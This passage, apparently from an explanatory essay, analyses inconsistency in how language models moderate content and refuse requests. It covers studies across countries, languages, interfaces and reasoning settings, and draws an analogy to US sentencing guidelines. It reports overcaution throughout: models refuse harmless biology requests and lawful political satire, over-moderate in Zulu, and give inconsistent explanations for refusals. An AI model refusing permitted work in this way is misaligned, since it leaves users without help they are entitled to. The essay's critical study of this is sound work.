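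In one example, an answer outlined a homeschool science course without evolution or climate change, as the parent had asked. Claude objected that leaving out established theories was inaccurate, while o3 found no false statements. In another example, an answer explained how banks assess loans. Claude accepted it, but o3 objected that it lacked a financial disclaimer. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to different readings of the specification, not to oversights. Explicit rules about omissions and disclaimers might therefore prevent some disagreements.

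A similar contrast appears outside policy decisions. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, differences between the texts accounted for 74% of the variance in models' sentiment scores but only 13% of the variance in their scores for integrity, arguably a vaguer concept.

Claude 4 Opus refused many harmless biology requests that Claude 4 Sonnet answered, including one for a study plan in synthetic biology. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to a separate safety filter on Opus, so the difference is between the services rather than in how the models interpret the specification.

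### The same product in different countries and languages

A single product can also treat the same request differently depending on where it comes from. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models for *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a study presented in February 2026. They sent sensitive statements and questions in 13 languages, and reached the hosted models through connections in 12 countries. They classed refusals as "hard" moderation and replies that were evasive, incomplete, misleading or full of disclaimers as "soft" moderation.

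Connections from Russia had the highest moderation rate, 33.0% compared with an average of 29.8%. But only three of the eight hosted models were available there. These included Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the highest moderation rate of all the models, but not GPT-4.1, which had the lowest. The difference in available models could therefore explain the whole gap.

Comparing one model's responses across locations avoids that problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated statements about German politics more than 50% of the time when queried from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. If this difference is real, local law probably doesn't explain it, since Germany has more reason than India to regulate speech about German politics. However, Lipphardt and colleagues selected this example for its large variation, so a repeat would probably find a smaller gap. They also sent each query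 only once, and up to half of the statements in each category were drawn at random and could differ between locations. Sending identical statements several times from every country would separate an effect of location from random variation between repeated queries and from differences between statements.

Moderation also varied by language. Soft moderation affected 24.9% of replies to Zulu prompts and 14.3% of replies to German ones. German prompts received more outright refusals, so the gap in total moderation was smaller, with 33.8% for Zulu and 27.6% for German. Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that models are overcautious in Zulu because they have seen little Zulu text. That would be a bias against Zulu speakers if the translations are equivalent and the graders are equally accurate in both languages.

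The graders are a concern because they disagreed widely about soft moderation. A classifier the researchers trained for this task found it in 54% of replies, while two general-purpose models found it in 16% and 17%. The classifier counted a reply that disagreed with the claim that gay people are a burden on society. The researchers defend this label because the reply does not go along with the user's hateful view, but many people would call it a normal answer. If graders apply such a broad category more readily in one language than in another, they will create a gap that isn't in the models' behavior. Human labels for a sample in each language would reveal this.

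Differences between models were much larger than those between countries. Claude 3.5 Haiku moderated 54.4% of statements about sexuality in the German collection, and GPT-4.1 moderated 6.9%. DeepSeek's hosted model moderated 41.4% of statements about religion in China, compared with 1.7% for GPT-4o-mini. The companies behind these models may well intend different policies, so the gaps aren't necessarily noise.

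When the researchers downloaded DeepSeek's model and ran it on their own servers, it moderated only about 24% of the statements about religion in China. Across all topics, the soft moderation rate was 26.8% for the hosted version and 23.2% for the downloaded one, although the paper's abstract gives the downloaded version the higher rate. Extra filters, hidden instructions or different settings could explain the difference. An investigator could check whether settings are the cause by matching them, but only DeepSeek knows which filters it intended to apply.

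### Web and programming interfaces

Developers usually reach a model through an API, which lets their software send it requests directly. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked whether the API and the public chat website moderate the same statements differently. In October 2025, they sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, once through each route, with the same opening instruction.

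GPT-4o compared the web and API replies to each statement and judged which was more moderated. It chose the web reply in 18% of pairs for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and the API reply in 13% of pairs for ChatGPT and 9% for Gemini. The abstract presents these percentages as the share of replies that were moderated.

| Who compared the replies | Gemini: web more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: web more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
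|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, working together | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

All three rows show a difference in the same direction, but chance could explain the first two. If neither interface were stricter, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 9 would occur about 12% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 18 to 13 about 47% of the time. The human reviewers found some moderation in 57% of Gemini's web replies and 55% of its API replies, and in 60% of ChatGPT's web replies and 58% of its API replies.

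Only Claude Haiku's judgments showed a large difference, and they matched the human reviewers' on 14% of the ChatGPT pairs. Length may have influenced those judgments, because ChatGPT's web replies were about twice as long as its API replies and had more room for warnings and caveats. But Gemini's web replies were shorter than its API replies, so length can't explain both results in the same way.

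Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the companies give ordinary users a more restricted service than developers. Their data don't establish this, because one reply per route (website or API) gives no baseline for how often two replies from the same route would differ. Ten runs through each route would provide that baseline. Any remaining gap could be intentional, since a company has reasons to be more careful with a public website that children might use. Undisclosed differences would still matter to researchers, because most audits test the API, while most people use the website.

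### Criticism of governments

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is a study by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026, the Board's staff asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten jurisdictions. Five of the jurisdictions, including China and Thailand, actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. The other five, including Chile and the UK, have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The staff ran each prompt five times, in English and from Australia.

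On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive jurisdictions and 14% of those about the permissive ones, but individual models differed widely.

| Model | Refusals, permissive jurisdictions | Refusals, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
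| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The table uses the figures in the report's text, which for several models conflict with a separate table on Taiwan. Models differed both in how often they refused and in how their refusals varied by jurisdiction. Claude Sonnet refused far more than Grok in both columns, while GPT-5.2 refused more than Llama on the permissive jurisdictions but less on the restrictive ones.

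Repeating the requests shows how much of this variation could be chance. Claude Sonnet refused all five requests for a flyer against each of the named leaders of China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, four out of five each for Turkey and Taiwan, two for Japan, one for Chile and none for the US or the UK. Across these nine leaders, two runs of the same request would have different outcomes 20% of the time on average. This occasion noise is considerable, but it can't explain refusal rates that range from 0% to 100%. The difference between the two models on Turkey's president also looks stable, because Gemini 3 Pro produced all five flyers criticizing him and Claude Sonnet produced only one.

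Most of the models show a gap in the same direction, so the average gap between the two groups of jurisdictions is not noise. The Oversight Board's standard is that models should help with lawful political criticism, and by that standard the gap is a bias. A company might defend it as a policy of protecting protesters from arrest. The models' own explanations don't settle the question. Claude Sonnet refused to write a flyer about Turkey's president on the grounds that it could not target any political figure, "regardless of country", yet it wrote every flyer requested about Donald Trump. The Board warns that such explanations are unreliable and draws no conclusion about what causes the gap.

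The two groups also differ in ways other than their speech laws. Taiwan has strong protections for free speech, but Claude Sonnet refused 47.5% of the requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive jurisdictions. That suggests the model reacts to politically sensitive topics in general, or to something in its training data about China.

The flyer prompt also placed the protest inside the country concerned, where taking part might be dangerous. The Board worries about demonstrators in Brisbane who want a flyer about China or Saudi Arabia, but its prompts did not describe that situation. Repeating the request for a protest in Brisbane would test whether the danger to protesters explains the refusals. If a model refused just as often, that explanation would be much less convincing.

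## Testing whether added reasoning reduces noise or moves it

One might expect a model that reasons through a rule before giving its verdict to reach the same verdict every time, and different models that reason through the same rule to agree with one another. Reasoning would then reduce every component of noise.

This hope draws on work that trains models to reason over written rules. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces the approach to Guan and colleagues, whose method, deliberative alignment, trains models to identify the policy relevant to a request and reason over it before responding. *STAR-1* (2025) applies it with eight written policies, one for each category of harm, each stating an objective and rules for handling requests. In content moderation, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models reason from whatever policy the developer supplies, with low, medium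 and high settings for how much they reason.

Such training is mainly meant to make answers safer, and it doesn't automatically make them more consistent. The models that Majumdar and colleagues tested all had the same policy but still disagreed about some posts.

### The test

To test how reasoning affects noise, an investigator can give the same cases to the same models under three conditions: no reasoning, short reasoning and long reasoning. Each condition needs several runs per case and a separate result for each of the three components of noise. For the model-railway forum's three models and 300 posts, ten runs per post in each condition would produce 27,000 verdicts.

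When comparing a model with and without reasoning, everything else should stay the same, which is difficult. Some companies recommend different sampling settings for the two modes, and some models have no setting that fully turns reasoning off. The same setting label can also mean very different amounts of reasoning. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, used light or medium reasoning settings on five models and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote an average of 33 reasoning tokens per answer, while Qwen3.5 wrote 2,639. The investigator should therefore record the length of each reasoning trace as well as the setting.

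*AdaGuard* (2026) describes a moderation model whose reasoning can be set to off, on or automatic. In automatic mode, the model predicts how difficult each policy is to apply to the text and writes a trace only for the difficult ones. An audit of such a model should include automatic mode as a fourth condition, because a borderline post might get a trace in one run and none in the next.

### How noise can move

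The three-model example shows why the test needs all three components. If reasoning made each model always give its more likely verdict, Model 1, which flags post B 80% of the time, would always flag it, and Model 2, which flags it 40% of the time, would never flag it. The second column of figures shows the result. The third column shows the opposite case, in which reasoning gives all three models the same chance of flagging each post, equal to their original average.

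| | Original | Each model settles on its likelier verdict | All models share the same chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level noise² | 0.0067 | 0.0417 | 0 |
| Stable pattern noise² | 0.0167 | 0.0694 | 0 |
| Occasion noise² | 0.1117 | 0 | 0.1350 |
| System noise² | 0.1350 | 0.1111 | 0.1350 |
| Two runs of one model disagree | 22.3% | 0% | 27.0% |
| Two different models disagree | 29.3% | 33.3% | 27.0% |

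These figures are arithmetic on an invented example, not a finding about what reasoning does.

When each model always gives its more likely verdict, occasion noise disappears, but system noise² falls by less than a fifth. Nearly all of that reduction comes from post D, which Model 3 used to flag 30% of the time and now never flags. Models 1 and 2's chances of flagging posts B and C used to differ by 0.4, and now the two models give opposite verdicts on both posts every time. An investigator who only reran each model would report a complete success, although two different models would disagree more often than before.

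In the last column, the models agree perfectly about how likely each post is to break the rule, but the total noise is unchanged. Users would still be affected by which run they got, but no longer by which model.

### Refusals by four open models

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested whether reasoning affects refusals in four open reasoning models with roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. The main tests used 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless requests from difficult test sets. Four classifiers labeled each final answer. For yes-or-no verdicts, an answer counted as a refusal if at least three classifiers labeled it as one.

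Ri and colleagues first tested whether the outcome was predictable before the model had written any visible reasoning. A model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. They trained a simple classifier to predict refusals from the hidden state at the first token of the reasoning trace. Given one refused request and one answered request, the classifier gave the refused one the higher score 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. The first word itself was a poor predictor, so the information was in the hidden state. This information appeared mostly as the model reached the end of the prompt.

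This result shows that the model is more likely to refuse some requests than others, but not that it treats any one request the same way every time. In the three-model example, a classifier given the exact probability of a violation in every case would score 92% on this measure, yet two runs of one model still disagree 22% of the time. The hidden state at the first token depends almost entirely on the prompt, which is identical in every run, so the classifier could hardly predict which runs would differ.

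Ri and colleagues then ran each request 32 times with thinking on and 32 times with it off, and compared the majority outcomes. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. With thinking on, no model improved on both harmful compliance (answering harmful requests) and over-refusal (refusing harmless ones). Qwen, Olmo and Phi tended to answer more requests of both kinds, while GPT-OSS tended to refuse more of both.

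A majority outcome can hide a large change in occasion noise. If a model refuses a request in 17 of 32 runs without thinking and in all 32 with thinking, the majority outcome stays the same, but the share of run pairs that disagree falls from about half to zero. If refusals drop from 17 to 16, the majority outcome changes, though the model's behavior has barely changed. Two sets of 32 runs in the same mode would have provided a baseline for how often the majority outcome changes by chance. The 32 runs per mode are more than enough to calculate occasion noise for each request, but the paper reports only majority outcomes and changes in refusal rates.

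The amount of thinking made little difference to the trade-off either. When Ri and colleagues cut traces short, most models answered fewer requests of both kinds than with complete traces. Making a model think past its usual stopping point changed little.

### Why a fixed opening hides occasion noise

The finding that seems most relevant to consistency is about the first part of the trace. For each request, Ri and colleagues generated eight traces and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From every cut, they generated eight final responses and calculated the refusal rate, *q*. They measured variation as 4*q*(1 − *q*), which is 1 when refusing and answering are equally likely and 0 when the outcome is certain, and averaged it over the traces.

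With the first 20% of the trace fixed, this measure was already below 0.2 for every model, and it fell further as the fixed part grew longer. Eight coin tosses would give 0.875 on average. With the usual correction for a limited number of runs, a value of 0.2 means that two answers from the same opening disagree about 11% of the time. Ri and colleagues conclude that the later reasoning mostly continues in the direction set by the opening.

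This doesn't mean that occasion noise is low, because a new run can begin with a different opening. The total variation for one request has two parts:

total variance = average variance within openings + variance between openings

The invented requests below all have a 60% chance of refusal.

| What the opening does | Variance within openings | Variance between openings | Total | Two fresh runs disagree |
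|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every opening leaves a 60% chance of refusal | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | 48% |
| Half the openings leave a 90% chance, half leave 30% | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 48% |
| 60% of openings always lead to refusal, 40% never do | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 48% |

In the last row, the outcome is certain once the opening is fixed, but a user who sends the request twice will get different outcomes 48% of the time. Ri and colleagues measured only the variance that remains when the opening is fixed. Because they generated eight openings per request, they could also calculate the variance between repeated requests, which would show how much occasion noise remains with thinking on.

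Another experiment in the same paper suggests that a trace's opening can matter a great deal. It tested SafePath, which starts every trace with the words "Let's think about safety first". For Olmo, harmful compliance fell from 71% to 31%, and over-refusal rose from 21% to 49%. For GPT-OSS, both rates changed by only about four percentage points. The inserted sentence is more one-sided than most openings a model would write itself, so the experiment doesn't show how much natural openings vary.

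Ri and colleagues also looked for swings between refusal and compliance within the traces. Three frontier models labeled each sentence as leaning toward refusal, toward compliance or neither, and between 15% and 34% of traces contained at least one swing. To test whether a swing affected the outcome, the researchers generated 100 final answers from just before it and 100 from just after it. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of swings made no statistically significant difference, and about three-quarters happened when at least 95% of answers already had the same outcome. However, with 100 answers on each side, a shift from 50% to 60% would not be significant, so the test misses moderate effects. Of the swings that did have a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested. A swing in the reasoning can therefore change the verdict, but in these models it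 seldom had a detectable effect.

### Training models on the same reasoning

Ri and colleagues also trained the four models with six published safety methods, including STAR-1. Of all these experiments, the STAR-1 training comes closest to testing the original hope, because it gives every model the same 1,000 examples of reasoning over written policies.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, before and after STAR-1 | Harmless requests refused, before and after STAR-1 |
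|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 41.0% | 6.0% → 45.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 39.2% | 21.2% → 49.8% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 35.8% | 38.5% → 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 71.7% | 44.9% → 14.8% |

Qwen, Olmo and Phi started with refusal rates that were far apart and ended with nearly the same ones. On harmless requests, the level noise² among these three fell from 0.018 to 0.0004. GPT-OSS moved in the opposite direction, going from the strictest of the four models to the most lenient. All six methods narrowed the range of over-refusal rates across the four models, from 39 percentage points to between 14 and 35.

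Shared training can therefore sometimes make models more similar in strictness, but here three of the models ended up refusing nearly half of the harmless requests. The rates also don't show whether those models refused the same requests, so stable pattern noise could have gone up or down. And because the comparison is between models before and after training, all with thinking on, it doesn't measure what the reasoning itself contributed.

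### Confidence after reasoning

The arithmetic example assumed that reasoning pushes each model toward certainty. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found this in models that classify text as safe or unsafe. For a Llama model trained for the task, many of the probabilities of answering "unsafe" were between 0.3 and 0.7 without reasoning, but most were below 0.1 or above 0.9 with it. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) describes a similar sharpening in graders' scores.

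But a model can reason its way to near certainty in a verdict it initially considered unlikely. In one of Chegini and colleagues' examples, a Llama model correctly began with only a 9% probability that a safe text was unsafe, but reached 99% by the end of its reasoning trace.

The probability after a trace has the same limitation as the refusal rate after a fixed opening, because it only measures how certain the verdict is given that trace. Another trace for the same text might end at 1%, and Chegini and colleagues' probabilities don't show how often that happens. If half the traces ended at 99% and half at 1%, every verdict would look certain, yet two runs would disagree about half the time. An audit of a reasoning model therefore can't use the final probability to find close cases and has to rerun the model with a new trace each time.

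### Evidence that reasoning steadies verdicts

In other studies, models were more consistent when they reasoned. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 13 graders compare pairs of answers to 650 questions. Each grader saw every pair in both orders, and a pair counted as inconsistent if the grader's preference changed. Easy pairs had answers from models of very different ability, while hard pairs had two answers from the same model, which were closer in quality.

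The graders normally explained their reasoning before giving a verdict. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues had them give only the verdict. The table shows the results averaged over the 13 graders.

| Pairs | Inconsistent with explanations | Inconsistent without | Graders that became less consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, all topics | 14.7% | 16.6% | 10 of 13 |
| Easy, safety questions | 15.7% | 19.4% | 10 of 13 |
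| Hard, all topics | 41.3% | 43.6% | 7 of 13 |
| Hard, safety questions | 35.7% | 41.6% | 9 of 13 |

Removing the explanations usually made graders less consistent, but the average effect was small and it varied widely between graders. On hard pairs, inconsistency rose by 57% for one Qwen model and fell by 25% for one version of DeepSeek-V3. That Qwen model and Llama 3.1 8B account for most of the increase on hard safety questions. Without them, average inconsistency rises only from 33.4% to 34.9%. Some graders, such as DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models that may have written a reasoning trace even when they gave no explanation, so the experiment probably understates the effect of reasoning for them.

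The measure combines the effect of order with chance variation between runs. In a separate check, Feng and colleagues repeated 800 comparisons 20 times each and estimated that a single judgment matches the most common one at least 97% of the time. Chance would then make at most about 6% of pairs look inconsistent, so most of the inconsistency on hard pairs comes from the order. Explanations may therefore help mainly by making graders less sensitive to order. That is useful for a service that compares answers, but not for a moderator who judges one post at a time.

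Feng and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b, the open model that OpenAI adapted to make the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model. gpt-oss-120b became somewhat more consistent as effort rose from low to high. Having graders write their criteria once for each question and reuse them for every pair helped more, reducing inconsistency by 16.1%. Feng and colleagues think graders otherwise shift their criteria from one pair to the next. This resembles the problem of varying openings, since a model that reasons from scratch each time can start with a different idea of what matters.

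Madur's study is closer to a test of agreement between models. Five frontier models each judged 100 moral scenarios yes or no, three times with thinking on and three times with it off (or at its minimum, for Gemini). Agreement, on a scale like kappa's, was 0.781 without thinking and 0.789 with it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Madur then looked at the 21 scenarios on which the models had disagreed when run without thinking. With thinking, agreement on these rose from 0.08 to 0.23, and the average number of model pairs that agreed on a scenario rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. The 95% interval for the first increase is −0.05 to 0.36, which includes zero. The second increase is significant on its own, but not after Madur corrects for the number of tests in the study.

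Madur selected these scenarios because the models disagreed on them when answering without thinking, so agreement would probably have risen somewhat in any second measurement. The models agreed perfectly on the other 79 by definition, so agreement there could only fall. Since overall agreement hardly changed, new disagreements on those 79 must have offset most of the gain on the disputed scenarios. The published figures imply about 27 fewer disagreements between pairs of models on the disputed scenarios and roughly 20 more on the others. Reasoning seems to have changed which scenarios the models disagreed on more than how often they disagreed.

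Thinking changed the majority verdict on 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Claude's stability is hard to interpret because the model barely reasoned. Madur also tested whether verdicts stayed the same under two kinds of change that shouldn't affect them, but each test had only ten base scenarios.

- **Rewording.** Every model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten of ten reworded pairs in both modes. Claude and DeepSeek went from ten to nine with thinking on.
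- **Demographic details.** DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts on three of ten scenarios without thinking and one with it. GPT-5.5 went from two to one, and no model got worse.

One or two scenarios account for each of these changes. They are compatible with a real benefit, but also with no effect at all.

Reasoning may also help a model keep its answer when a user objects. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), Qwen3-32B changed its answers to knowledge questions under pushback more often with thinking off than with it on. With thinking on, though, its trace still supported the original, correct answer in about half of the cases where it first gave in. *ConsisGuard* (2026) addresses this mismatch between trace and answer in moderation models by scoring whether a verdict follows from the model's written reasoning about the policy. A trace that identifies no hate speech but ends in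 "harmful" would score badly. In an audit, a check like this could separate runs that interpret the rule differently from runs that interpret it the same way but give different verdicts.

### Run-to-run variation on ordinary tasks and in agents

The widest set of repeated runs comes from tasks unrelated to policy. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran models up to 30 times each on six tasks, including programming, science questions and writing sonnets. It also varied the reasoning effort for three of the models, with ten runs at each setting. More effort produced more tokens, but it neither raised scores reliably nor made them vary less from run to run. Larger models from the same family did have steadier scores.

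The result on effort concerns only overall scores, which can miss variation in the answers to individual questions. In a separate breakdown by Potatmitis and colleagues, shifts in a whole run's score accounted for only 0.6% of the variance across models. Another 26.7% remained unexplained after they accounted for the task, the model, the question, the interactions among these, the run and the number of tokens. Since each model answered each question many times, this unexplained part should consist mainly of occasion noise. They did not report how it changed with reasoning effort.

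*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two runs of an AI agent on the same task agreed in 90% to 99% of cases without thinking, but in 65% to 94% with thinking.

### Which components the studies measured

| Study | Level noise | Stable pattern noise | Occasion noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ri and colleagues | Each model's refusal rate | Not measured | Only after a fixed opening |
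| Chegini and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Only the probability after a given trace |
| Feng and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Combined with the effect of answer order |
| Madur | Combined with pattern noise in the agreement score | Combined with level noise | Three runs per scenario, without a comparison of the two modes |
| Potatmitis and colleagues | Not measured for a shared policy | Not measured for a shared policy | Variation in overall scores at each effort setting |
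| Jia and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Agreement between runs, with and without thinking |

None of these studies reported all three components of noise both with and without reasoning, and none isolated stable pattern noise in either mode. The lack of data on stable pattern noise is the largest gap, because in the arithmetic example that component would increase most if models settle on their likelier verdicts. The results for occasion noise also conflict. Graders were usually somewhat more consistent when they gave explanations, while agents were less consistent when they reasoned. The tasks differ so much that both results could be right.

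Madur's data could fill part of this gap without new runs. Five models judged the same 100 scenarios three times with thinking on and three times with it off, and Madur has published all 2,963 usable responses. Anyone could apply the formulas from the three-model example to these responses and compare all three components between the two modes. However, the scenarios have no written policy, so some of the lasting disagreement would come from the models' own moral standards. Testing the original hope would require repeating the design with posts and a shared rule.

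## Reducing noise by rules, voting and separate review

It is still unclear whether reasoning reduces noise. The effects of sharper rules, voting and changes in procedure are easier to predict, because each affects a known part of the noise.

| Remedy | What it can reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sharper definitions and decided examples | All three components, on posts that the new text settles | Disagreement about every other post |
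| Majority of several runs of one model | Occasion noise | The model's strictness and quirks |
| Majority of different models | All three components | Errors that the models share |
| One post per prompt, fixed model versions | Occasion noise from neighboring posts and updates | Chance variation between runs |
| Stored precedents | All three components, on posts like one already decided | Disagreement about new kinds of post |
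| Sending unstable cases to people | Occasion noise in close cases | Errors that the model repeats every time |

### The federal sentencing guidelines

The US federal sentencing guidelines, in use since November 1987, are the best-measured attempt to reduce noise with rules. They sort cases into a grid of 258 boxes by the seriousness of the offense and the offender's criminal record. Each box gives a range of sentences, with the top about 25% above the bottom. Until 2005, judges could go outside the range only for limited reasons, such as a prosecutor's statement that the defendant had helped convict someone else.

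Researchers couldn't give real judges the same case twice, but many courthouses assign cases at random. With enough cases, each judge in a courthouse gets a similar mix, so lasting differences between their average sentences are level noise.

Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (*Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, 1999) used this method to compare sentences from 1984–85 with those from 1994–95. They calculated how much of the variance came from each judge's overall tendency and how much came from judges treating particular types of offense differently. The second share is the closest they could get to pattern noise. The months in the table are the square roots of the variances.

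| | 1984–85 | 1994–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall tendency, same 42 judges in nine cities | 2.32% (7.9 months) | 1.24% (7.6 months) |
| Overall tendency, all judges in 41 cities | 2.40% (8.9 months) | 1.64% (9.7 months) |
| Reaction to offense type, nine cities | 5.15% (11.7 months) | 6.94% (18.0 months) |
| Reaction to offense type, 41 cities | 6.04% (14.1 months) | 4.80% (16.6 months) |

The share in the top row fell by almost half, which is the main reason Hofer and his co-authors claim a "modest but meaningful success". The share fell because sentences as a whole varied more, and their standard deviation grew from about 52 months to about 68. Measured in months, the top row barely changed, and judges' differing reactions to types of offense grew in both samples. In the 41 cities, judges accounted for less of the variation in drug sentences than before the guidelines, but for more of it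 in robbery and immigration cases.

*Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) provides stronger evidence that level noise fell. It analyzed 77,201 cases from 26 court offices, using a statistical model that allows for chance differences between caseloads. The expected difference between the average sentences of two judges in the same office fell from 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87 to 11%, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93.

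The guidelines may not have caused the whole drop. The largest drop came in 1988–89, when only about half of new cases fell under them. Anderson and colleagues suspect that a 1986 law setting minimum sentences for drug crimes contributed substantially. They also measured only the sentences that judges announced. Before the guidelines, parole officials used their own grid to decide when most prisoners were released, so time served may have varied less than the announced sentences.

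### After the guidelines became advisory

In January 2005, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Booker* that the guidelines were only advisory, and two decisions in December 2007 gave judges more freedom. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, measured the effect in about 270,000 randomly assigned cases. The table shows the standard deviation between judges in the same courthouse. The last column covers below-range sentences that the prosecution had not requested.

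| Period | Sentence length, all cases | Sentence length, no mandatory minimum | Rate of sentences below the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2000–April 2003, binding | 2.6 months | 1.6 months | 4.3 points |
| May 2003–January 2005, binding, stricter appeals | 4.0 months | 3.2 months | 3.2 points |
| January 2005–November 2007, advisory | 4.7 months | 2.4 months | 5.9 points |
| December 2007–September 2009, advisory, more freedom | 5.3 months | 3.3 months | 7.4 points |

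Yang concludes that differences between judges doubled after *Booker* made the guidelines advisory, but that compares the first period with the last, and half of the increase in the first column came before the ruling. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the spread in sentence length was about the same in 2009 as just before *Booker*. The last column gives clearer evidence that the ruling mattered, because judges began to differ much more in how often they went below the guideline range.

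The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) compared 413 judges in 30 cities by how far their sentences were, on average, from the guideline minimum. It found that the average gap between a city's harshest and most lenient judges grew from 18.2 percentage points in 2005–07 to 27.6 points in 2011–17, with increases in 25 of the 30 cities. *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, from TRAC, a data center at Syracuse University, covers 2016 to 2020. In half of the 159 courthouses, the judges' highest and lowest median sentences were at least 16 months apart. TRAC cautions that such gaps don't by themselves prove unwarranted disparity.

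### Discretion that moved to prosecutors

Critics often object that the guidelines moved discretion from judges to prosecutors. If the charge and the quantity of drugs largely fix the sentence, whoever chooses the charge or establishes the quantity has more influence over it. Anderson and colleagues note that an undercover agent often decides how much of a drug to buy or sell in a sting. Prosecutors' policies also varied widely. Judges could reduce a sentence for a defendant's help to the prosecution only if the prosecutor asked, and in 1994 they did so in 8.5% of cases in Connecticut and 49.3% in eastern Pennsylvania.

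Researchers can't use the random assignment of cases to judges to measure how much disparity this caused, because if lenient and harsh prosecutors appear equally often before every judge, their differences cancel out in the judges' averages. Hofer and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that a before-and-after comparison is impossible without data on prosecutors' decisions before the guidelines.

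Yang found indirect evidence that prosecutors charge cases differently depending on the judge. Under random assignment, every judge in a courthouse should see about the same share of cases with a mandatory minimum, but the shares differed, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points in 2000–03 and 3.5 points after December 2007. Prosecutors can add charges after they learn who the judge is, and Yang concludes in the published version of the study, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), that they appear to do so selectively.

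In content moderation, the prosecutor's counterpart is whatever prepares the case before a model judges it, such as the filter that selects posts for review or the software that sets how much of the thread to include. The hobby forum's harassment rule applies only if readers can identify the target from the post or its thread. A post that says "he should be run over by his own locomotive" breaks the rule if an earlier message names the man. If the software supplies only the last two messages and his name is in the one before them, the model may miss the violation. A sharper definition of a target would make the number of messages supplied more important, which is another reason to test the complete service.

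### Rewriting a content policy

The guidelines suggest that a detailed rule can make decision-makers more alike in their average strictness without resolving their disagreements over particular kinds of case. A content policy rewrite therefore works best when it starts from those disagreements. The forum can sort its disputed posts by what the dispute is about, such as sarcasm or quoted insults, and add a definition or an example ruling for the most common ones.

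Suppose post C in the three-model example is a sarcastic compliment. The forum adds a decided example that allows such posts, and all three models now follow it every time.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Level noise² | 0.0067 | 0.0029 |
| Stable pattern noise² | 0.0167 | 0.0088 |
| Occasion noise² | 0.1117 | 0.0708 |
| System noise² | 0.1350 | 0.0825 |
| Chance that two verdicts differ | 27% | 16.5% |

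All three components fall, because the models had disagreed about post C both with one another and from run to run. Real models may only partly follow the example, or may apply it too broadly, as ShieldGemma did with Chance and Chang's exception for reclaimed slurs. The forum should therefore test each new example on similar posts that should get the opposite verdict, such as sarcasm that contains a real insult.

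An exception can bring back the noise that a definition removed. A line such as "use your judgment in unusual cases" gives each model the kind of freedom that judges gained in 2005, and the models may differ over what is unusual. Whether a policy should leave room for judgment is a question of value, but the forum can run the same posts with and without the line to measure how much it reduces consistency.

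### Voting with one model

With an odd number of runs, the majority verdict is "violation" if more than half of the runs find one. For three runs, that means three violations, with probability *p*³, or exactly two, with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*):

chance of a majority for "violation" = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.8, this is 0.512 + 0.384, or about 0.90. The corresponding formula for five runs is *p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + 10*p*³(1 − *p*)².

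| One run | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
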